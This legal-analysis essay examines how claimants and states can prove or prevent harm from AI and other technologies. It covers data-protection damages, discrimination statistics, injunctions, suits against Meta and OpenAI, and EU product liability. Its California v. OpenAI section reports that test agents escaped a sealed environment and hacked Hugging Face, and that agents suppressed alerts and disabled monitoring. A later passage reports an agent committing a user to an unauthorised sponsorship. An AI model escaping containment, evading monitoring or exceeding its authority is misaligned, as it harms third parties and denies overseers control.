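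The Dresden judges did not require evidence of psychological harm, or even proof that a claimant had visited a website with the tracking software. That is difficult to reconcile with the EU court's requirement of actual damage, unless loss of control itself counts as damage. By contrast, Freshfields reports that one German appeal court dismissed a claim because the claimant had not proved any loss of control.

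Individual evidence can greatly increase an award. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes a case in which the EU's anti-fraud office implied in a press release that the claimant was guilty. The claimant had medical evidence and could show that an offer of a professorship was withdrawn with explicit mention of the allegations. When a company misuses the data of millions of people, few of them could produce similar evidence.

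### The farmer and the power company

Climate litigation is the closest precedent for a harm with thousands of contributors. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, classifies environmental degradation as a complex risk with slow, diffuse effects, and expects some of AI's cultural and informational effects to build up gradually too.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, Peru, whose house lies below a glacial lake. He feared that melting ice would make the lake burst its banks. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, in Germany. He asked RWE to pay about €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, because an estimate attributed that share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to the company.

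On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable under the German law that protects property from interference. Neither the distance between Germany and Peru nor the existence of other emitters ruled out a claim against RWE. Luciano Lliuya lost because the risk to his own house was too small. Based on expert evidence, the court put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1%, and found that any water that did arrive would be too shallow and slow to do serious structural damage. He could not appeal further. A neighbour living nearer the river might have had a better case.

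If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer could not defend itself merely by saying that it was one contributor among many. But Luciano Lliuya could calculate RWE's share because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whatever its source. By contrast, one false answer may persuade nobody while another spreads to millions of people, and chatbots also correct false beliefs. A developer that supplies 10% of the world's chatbot answers has therefore not necessarily caused 10% of any fall in trust.

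The designer can prove that she has lost half her income, whereas the farmer could show only a 1% risk. But the law protects his house from interference, and she has no comparable right to keep her customers.

### When group statistics are enough

American discrimination law lets claimants prove discrimination by showing its effect on a group. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer can be liable for disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking test that disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

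Suppose hiring software screens 1,000 applicants under 40 and passes 150 of them, then screens 1,000 equally qualified older applicants and passes 100. The gap is about 3.4 standard deviations, and courts commonly treat anything above two or three as unlikely to be chance. At the younger group's rate, another 50 older applicants would have passed. Those 50 are only 5.6% of the 900 older applicants the software rejected, so none of the 900 could show that age was more likely than not the reason.

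In an ordinary negligence case, all 900 would lose. But in employment class actions, once claimants prove a discriminatory practice, courts have often required the employer to show that a particular applicant would have been rejected anyway. When nobody can tell who would have got the jobs, some courts have divided the lost pay among everyone eligible.

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing this approach on AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants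 aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the software disadvantages older people. Workday can ask Judge Lin to break up the collective after discovery, and it has argued that its customers use the tools in different ways. If customers' settings matter more than Workday's scoring, the claimants may need a separate comparison for each employer, each with fewer applicants. With only 100 applicants in each age group, the same pass rates of 15% and 10% would differ by about 1.1 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

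## Can a court act before anyone has suffered provable damage?

Derek Mobley can point to more than 100 lost job opportunities, but many people who worry about AI have lost nothing yet. Suppose Ms Hale's medicine app had given her slightly excessive doses for a year. Her liver still works normally, but her doctor thinks she is now more likely to develop liver disease. She could ask for compensation for the risk, for the cost of regular liver tests, or for an order that makes the company fix the app. Courts usually refuse to compensate risk alone and disagree about whether to award the cost of tests, but they can order the company to fix the app before anyone falls ill.

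### Is exposure to a risk damage?

The leading English case is *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co.* (2007). Employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed pleural plaques, patches of scar tissue on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they show that someone has inhaled enough asbestos to be at risk of fatal diseases. The workers claimed compensation for the plaques, the risk of disease, and their anxiety about that risk.

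The House of Lords held that none of these was damage. A claimant must be appreciably worse off, in his health or his finances, and symptomless plaques did not meet that test. The risk of a future illness did not count either, although a claimant who proves some other injury can recover for the risk that it will get worse. The men also argued that the plaques, the risk and the anxiety together amounted to damage, but the judges held that things that are not damage separately do not become damage when combined. After learning of his plaques, one man had developed clinical depression, which English law does treat as an injury. He lost because his employer could not have foreseen that someone of ordinary resilience would react that way.

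This is less harsh than it sounds, because a worker with plaques can still sue if he later gets cancer. But the Scottish Parliament thought the result wrong, and in 2009 it passed a statute that treats plaques as damage.

The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, had worked for about three years among asbestos insulation at Grand Central Terminal in New York. He was healthy, but his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos disease at between 1% and 5%. He sued the railway under a federal statute for his distress. The Court held that he could not recover damages unless he developed symptoms. It reasoned that contact with dangerous substances is so common that juries could not reliably separate serious fears from trivial ones. It added that allowing such claims would expose companies to unlimited and unpredictable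 liability, and that paying healthy people might leave too little money for sick ones.

Those reasons apply at least as strongly to chatbots. Far more people have used one than ever worked with asbestos, most chatbot users seem unharmed, and Buckley could at least quantify his risk.

### Paying for check-ups

Buckley also asked for the cost of medical check-ups. The Court refused him a lump sum but left open a narrower remedy, such as a fund that pays for tests as people have them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have let him recover the cost because a careful doctor would recommend the tests now, whether or not he later developed cancer.

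Some American states accept that argument. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), residents of a New Jersey town had drunk water polluted by the town's landfill. The state's Supreme Court let them recover the cost of medical monitoring but not damages for the unquantified risk of disease. California followed in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), which concerned people living near a dump for toxic factory waste. California judges consider how much of the substance the claimant absorbed, how toxic it is, how far it raised her risk, how serious the disease would be, and whether early detection would help. The highest courts of Michigan and New York have refused such claims from people with no physical injury.

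In California, Ms Hale would have a reasonable claim for her liver tests. A teenager who has spent months talking to a companion chatbot would find it harder to claim for depression screening. Screening is cheap and catching depression early helps, but he would also have to show how much the chatbot had raised his risk, and researchers have not yet quantified that. No court appears to have awarded monitoring costs over a chatbot.

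### How likely must the harm be?

A court can also order someone to stop before any harm occurs. English lawyers call this a *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction. Judges ask whether there is a strong probability that the defendant will otherwise violate the claimant's rights, and whether the harm would be too serious for money to make up for. American federal courts have a similar rule for preliminary injunctions. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court said that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. California's judges have more freedom. They weigh the claimant's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other.

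A test that starts with likelihood works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an experiment with AI agents has a 5% chance of disabling a hospital network and doing $400 million of damage, and that a safer testing environment would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million, so the safer environment is worth buying, but a judge who asks only whether the damage is likely would refuse to order it.

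In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste, without waiting for a disaster. The majority thought serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but wrote that a smaller probability should be enough if the possible harm is grave. His opinion is not binding, but it is one of the clearest judicial statements of the argument people now make about advanced AI.

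### A blocked account

In April 2026 a San Francisco judge issued a preventive order against OpenAI. A woman suing as Jane Doe says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues, and later threatened to kill her.

According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI's automated safety system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day an employee reviewed the account and decided the deactivation was a mistake, and OpenAI restored it. Doe reported him to the company in November. OpenAI allegedly told her the report was "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and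 communicating bomb threats. He was found unfit to stand trial, and by April he was about to be released from a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state.

Doe sued on 9 April. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), dated the next day, she asked for an immediate order, a hearing on a longer injunction, and early access to evidence. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn told OpenAI to keep the account blocked until 6 May, when the court would consider the longer injunction. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) adds that OpenAI had to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs within four days.

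Kahn did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had caused anything. Doe's request was also unusually easy to grant. She had already suffered panic attacks and months of harassment, so she was asking the judge to prevent more of the same. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, so obeying the order required almost nothing further from it. The order may not have protected her much, because the man could have opened another account or used another company's chatbot.

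The chat logs may prove more useful to Doe. She had never seen them, and her complaint relied on what the man had sent her and on his descriptions of his conversations. By requesting measures to prevent future harm, she obtained, within days, evidence about the past harm for which she wants damages.

### Why a state does not need a victim

An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, sues on behalf of the public and does not have to show that any particular person lost anything. One of the main tools is the civil penalty, which a company pays to the state for each violation of a statute. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), public prosecutors can claim up to $2,500 per violation and, unlike private claimants, do not have to show lost money or property.

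In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that a jury had found 43,899,720 wilful violations, in which Meta misled Facebook users about their data, misinformation and hate speech. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have come to about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to roughly $570 per violation. The suit arose from the use of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Individual users would have struggled to show how that misuse had harmed them, as did the four million iPhone users in Richard Lloyd's English case.

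The other main tool is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Traditional examples are a blocked highway and a polluted river. Authorities can ask a court to order abatement, which requires whoever is responsible to stop the interference or pay to clear it up.

### *New Mexico v. Meta*

A separate New Mexico case against Meta used both tools. Before suing in 2023, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had investigators create a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. He said sexualised content and approaches from predators soon flooded the account, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

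No child was behind the profile, so nobody could have claimed damages for what happened to it. The state could use it to test Meta's public assurances about safety. Getty's lawyers also staged their own evidence, and the judge disregarded most of it because real users did not write prompts like theirs. A decoy profile is open to the same objection if it behaves unlike a real teenager's, but the adults who contacted this one were real and acted on their own initiative.

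On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and set a civil penalty of $375 million, equal to the maximum for 75,000 violations. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) incorrectly calls this sum damages.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury and ruled for the state on 6 August. He compared Meta's platforms to polluting factories, with psychological harm to children as the pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta must pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. Lopez (2026) describes the money as funding for an abatement programme in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*. The judge also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, better age checks,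 and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18.

The judge found that the platforms were a "significant contributing factor" to the mental health crisis among the state's young people. That finding concerns a population, whereas K.G.M. had to persuade a jury about her own illness. If social media caused a third of the depression among New Mexico's teenagers, no teenager could prove her case from that statistic alone, but the state could show that the platforms had greatly increased the total.

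Torrez did not get everything he wanted. Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, although claimants had most often blamed these features. He thought it unfair to restrict them for Meta when its competitors use them too, and The Piñon Post reports that he also saw problems with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the new features, and Meta plans to appeal. The two sums total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at roughly $60 billion.

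### *California v. OpenAI*

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a case that is the most direct test so far of whether a court will act on the danger of advanced AI itself. It arose from an incident that July, when OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Hundreds of these agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

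The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It lists other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. It also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

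The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint's opening account does not describe all 80 or show how many affected anyone outside OpenAI, so some may have been trivial. The state blames OpenAI for the uncertainty, saying the company answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A private claimant would normally have had to sue before demanding any documents.

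The state's first legal theory, under the UCL, is that OpenAI's safety practices were inadequate and that the company deceived its customers and the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring. Its second is that testing dangerous agents this way is a public nuisance, because it threatens everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. Bonta wants remedies including court-ordered changes and financial penalties (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). He has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), but he has not asked for compensation for anyone.

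The state therefore does not have to put a value on the damage. Hugging Face could probably prove what it spent on investigators and repairs, but that sum might be small compared with the danger the attack revealed. Compensation law is poorly suited to such near misses, which do little damage but come from a failure that could do a great deal. Some scholars would use punitive damages in these cases, while civil penalties require no compensable loss.

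The size of the penalties would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each misleading statement that reached a Californian is a violation, a million of them could cost $2.5 billion. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting misleading communications about its pelvic implants, so the deception claim would probably bring the largest penalties.

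OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone reports that he also said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. The point about other labs is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled its own customers, but it could matter more to the remedy, because Biedscheid refused to restrict features that Meta's competitors also use. OpenAI can also argue that it has fixed the failure, so the court has nothing to abate. The state has anticipated this argument by citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

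Many private claims fail because causation can't be proved, but it should be comparatively easy to prove here because OpenAI itself announced that its agents had carried out the attack. The parties will probably argue about whether the safeguards were reasonable and what the company had promised. The court has not yet ruled on any substantive issue.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court to halt the development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the UCL alone and seeks an injunction, not money. Much of its evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly"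 at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements would help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are weaker proof that the danger is likely enough for an injunction. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate about AI in general, not about what Anthropic will do, and it is well short of "likely". A judge who followed Justice Ryan's reasoning might think 25% more than enough for a harm that grave. She would then have to ask whether stopping five American companies would reduce the risk or merely let developers elsewhere take the lead.

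The groups face obstacles that Bonta does not. They must show that they lost money or property, though this may be manageable. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation meets this requirement if it diverts staff time from its existing mission to counter an unfair practice, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit. The groups also cannot claim civil penalties, and to sue for public nuisance they would need an injury different in kind from everybody else's, which may be why they did not bring that claim. California's courts can also decline to hear a UCL claim that would make them set complex economic policy, and a request to halt an industry's research could easily fall into that category.

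Private groups do sometimes get past the first stage. Environmental nonprofits sued Exxon Mobil in California over plastic waste, alleging public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of their case continue in its *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025). But their complaint was about waste that already existed, and most of what the AI groups fear has not happened.

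### Where public nuisance stops

Critics say public nuisance has no clear limits. If it covers anything that harms many people, an attorney general could use it against makers of sugary drinks, fast cars or violent films, and one judge would be making policy that belongs to the legislature.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court largely agreed in 2021. A trial judge had ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards ending the state's opioid epidemic, after finding that its misleading marketing had helped create a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed the order five to one. It reasoned that nuisance law deals mainly with land use and criminal conduct, that people harmed by a product suffer private injuries, and that the company no longer controlled the pills once it had sold them. It also worried that a manufacturer could be liable indefinitely for how strangers used a lawful product.

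California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses, because they had promoted it for indoor use despite knowing it was dangerous. In *People v. PepsiCo*, Los Angeles County blames PepsiCo and Coca-Cola for pollution from plastic bottles. A trial judge let the nuisance claim proceed, and on 7 January 2026 the Court of Appeal declined to review that decision immediately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had urged the court to reject nuisance liability for merely making and selling a lawful, commonly used product. The appeal judges have not endorsed the county's theory, and a New York judge dismissed a similar suit against PepsiCo in 2024.

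The Oklahoma court's objection about control is a bigger problem for some AI suits than for others. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has asked a court to abate ChatGPT as a public nuisance, partly because children have allegedly become addicted to it. OpenAI can reply that customers decide how to use ChatGPT, much as patients and doctors decided how to use the pills. But OpenAI runs every conversation on its own computers, so it keeps far more control than a drug maker does. The objection is weaker still in the California case, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own research environment, nobody had bought them as a product, and OpenAI could have shut them down.

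California's harder task will be to identify a public right. Hugging Face's servers are private property, and OpenAI can argue that a break-in violates only the owner's rights. Bonta will have to persuade the court that everyone who depends on networked computers shares a right to be free of such attacks, just as everyone who uses a highway shares a right to find it open.

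## Which legal rules make AI harm easier to prove?

Unlike an attorney general, Ms Hale normally has to sue before she can demand a company's documents. The app company or the developer that licensed it the model has the best evidence about her overdose, including the test results, the logs of other users' dosage questions, and the emails about whether to delay the launch. Tran argues that such imbalances systematically disadvantage claimants. Some legal rules give a claimant access to the evidence, some presume a fact that she cannot prove, and some compensate her without that evidence.

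### Getting hold of the evidence

American discovery rules give claimants the most access to evidence. In federal court, claimants can obtain all relevant material, except privileged material such as legal advice, if the burden of producing it is proportionate to what is at stake. Ms Hale's lawyers could also question the company's engineers under oath before trial. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records. If it destroys electronic files to keep them from her, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the files would have hurt its case.

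Courts in continental Europe usually order much less disclosure. A German judge can tell the company to produce a document, but Ms Hale generally has to identify it and explain why it matters, which she can't do for a test report she doesn't know exists. English courts order wider disclosure, though lawyers there do not routinely question the other side's staff before trial. A European claimant can also ask an American federal judge to order discovery from a company in the United States for use in a case at home, but the judge can refuse.

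Discovery in the New York Times' case against OpenAI extended to the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally erased user-deleted conversations within 30 days, and it objected that the order made it break its privacy promises. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

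The next dispute concerned the sample of 20 million conversations that the newspapers eventually won. OpenAI said 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, and wanted to search it itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang insisted on the whole sample, partly because conversations that copied nothing could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Calculating an error rate also requires the harmless conversations. Fifty wrong dosage answers would be alarming among a thousand questions, but much less so among ten million.

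### Records that companies must keep

Discovery produces only what a company has kept. The AI Act, the EU's main regulation of AI, requires "high-risk" systems such as hiring software to record events automatically while they run. Companies must keep those logs for at least six months, and the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending package, the AI omnibus, delayed a core part of the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

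Even then, the duties will not cover many of the harms people sue over. A companion chatbot is not ordinarily a high-risk system, so the Act does not require its developer to log conversations. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Someone injured by a defective product has three years to sue from the time she should have known about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, and the company may lawfully have deleted the logs by then. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and the businesses that build on their models, but not for injured users.

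Logs matter most when an AI agent acts on someone's behalf. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts treat the record of what the user and the agent did as the main evidence, and look for the point where the agent departed from its authorised task. One of the paper's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A full log would show what he had asked for and whether the agent asked him to confirm the deal.

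Yao would make this kind of logging part of a developer's duty of care. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's observable behaviour, including the goals it pursued and the safeguards built into it, as evidence of fault by the people who made or deployed it. No court appears to have adopted either proposal. California has passed a narrower rule, AB 316. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim just by saying that the system acted autonomously, but the claimant must still prove causation.

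### The new Product Liability Directive

The biggest change in Europe is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 Product Liability Directive and, like it, imposes strict liability on manufacturers. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). The old rules still apply to earlier products, and it is not obvious when a chatbot that changes every few weeks reached the market. A substantially modified product can count as a new one, so courts will have to decide whether putting a new model behind the same app is a substantial modification.

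Software is now expressly a product. American courts have not settled whether it is, and in England the same question would probably defeat a strict liability claim by Ms Hale. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A manufacturer is also responsible for its updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as it controls the software.

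An app developer may still argue that it supplied only information. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise excludes mere information. Ms Hale can reply that her app is a program that malfunctioned when it generated its answer, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's words. Her reading seems better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

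The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user with diagnosed depression could therefore claim without any physical injury, which American negligence law rarely allows. Distress alone would not be enough under the directive. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage.

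To get evidence, Ms Hale must start proceedings and show enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, rather than as ten million raw log entries. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond what Belgian courts can now order.

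### What the court will presume

Ms Hale must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several rebuttable presumptions can help her. A court treats a presumed fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. The directive allows the defendant to rebut each presumption but doesn't specify how, so the last column below gives examples.

| The court presumes | If | The company might rebut this by |
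|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence as required | Proving in some other way that the app was as safe as users could expect |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Showing that the breach did not make the product less safe |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Showing that someone had tampered with the app |
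| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Showing that another cause, such as an earlier disease, was responsible |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | Disputing the difficulty or the likelihood, or disproving the presumed fact |

These rules fit Ms Hale's case well. Twice the safe dose is arguably an obvious malfunction, and liver failure is typical of an overdose. If the evidence about her earlier liver disease is evenly balanced, she wins with the presumption of a causal link and would lose without it.

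The directive's presumptions are less helpful to a user who blames a chatbot for her depression. The company can argue that, on current research, depression is not a typical result of using an overly agreeable chatbot. She would then have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult. Under the preamble, she need not explain how an AI system works or why that makes causation hard to prove. But she must still show that the causal link is "likely", a term the directive does not define.

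If "likely" means above 50%, the presumption adds almost nothing in Ireland, where courts already decide on the balance of probabilities. It would help claimants more in Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be convinced of a fact, a standard well above 51%. A survey that implies a 19% probability of causation would not be enough by itself in either country.

The company also has a "development risk" defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the product. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries, including Germany, that have chosen to keep the defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. The defence should weaken for sycophantic chatbots as researchers publish more about the chatbots' effects.

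### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers only the types of damage it lists. It would not compensate Wolf River for harm to its reputation, the Austrian whose postal company guessed his politics, or older job applicants rejected by software. It also excludes pure economic loss, so the Siri buyers could not have used it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving clients to bear the losses their AI agents cause. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses her money. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes Hugging Face. Other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, still apply to harms that the directive omits, with their own standards of proof.

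### Late and uneven national laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of these are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reports that its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law applies from 9 December. On 4 December, Januschewsky wrote that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament.

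An Austrian claimant cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. But the judge must interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for losses caused by its delay in implementing the directive.

National drafts also differ on points that matter to AI claimants. Finland and Sweden describe the "excessive difficulties" threshold in less demanding terms, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents by organising information it already has, while Finland's does not. A claimant who needs an error rate calculated from raw logs might therefore do better in Denmark than in Finland.

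### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, it would have covered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and the burden of proof in suits over damage caused by AI. The proposal did not restrict claims to listed types of damage, so it could have helped people claim for reputational or financial harm wherever national law compensates it. Courts could have ordered companies to preserve evidence, and a person whose request for evidence a provider had refused could have asked a court to order disclosure before suing.

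The proposal's main presumption linked a company's carelessness to what the AI system produced. If Ms Hale proved that the company had carelessly skipped the dosage check, the court could have presumed that this led to the wrong answer, if that was reasonably likely. She would still have had to prove that the answer damaged her liver. The proposal would therefore have addressed Gabriel Weil's worry about tracing a bad output back to a skipped test, but it would have done little to help a claimant whose depression has several possible causes, or to help Wolf River prove why its customers cancelled.

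The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's future had already looked poor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the proposal would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Some member states and members of the European Parliament objected, Euronews (2025) reported, but the Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

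The dispute has revived since AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wanted these to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer on compensation, because the Act lets regulators fine companies but gives injured people no right to damages.

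### When nobody can identify the cause

Judges have made exceptions to the ordinary rules of proof, mostly in cases about accidents and industrial disease. *Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court could infer carelessness because the defendant controlled the warehouse and barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

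A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has similar control. But the inference works only if careful companies rarely have such accidents, and language models make mistakes however careful the developer is, as Judge Cason stressed in *Walters*. The doctrine suits an agent that escapes from a supposedly sealed test environment better than an ordinary false answer. It also supplies missing proof of breach, but the lack of that proof is not usually the main problem in a mental injury case.

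In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it. California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his, a rule known as alternative liability. Suppose Ms Hale put her question to two apps, and neither company had checked its app's dosage answers. Only one app told her to take the dangerous dose, but she has forgotten which, and neither company kept a log. A judge could apply the same rule and make each company liable unless it could show that its app did not give that answer, which would give the companies a reason to keep logs. The rule would not help her if one of the companies had been careful.

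Market-share liability extends this idea to a whole industry. Judith Sindell developed a tumour she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

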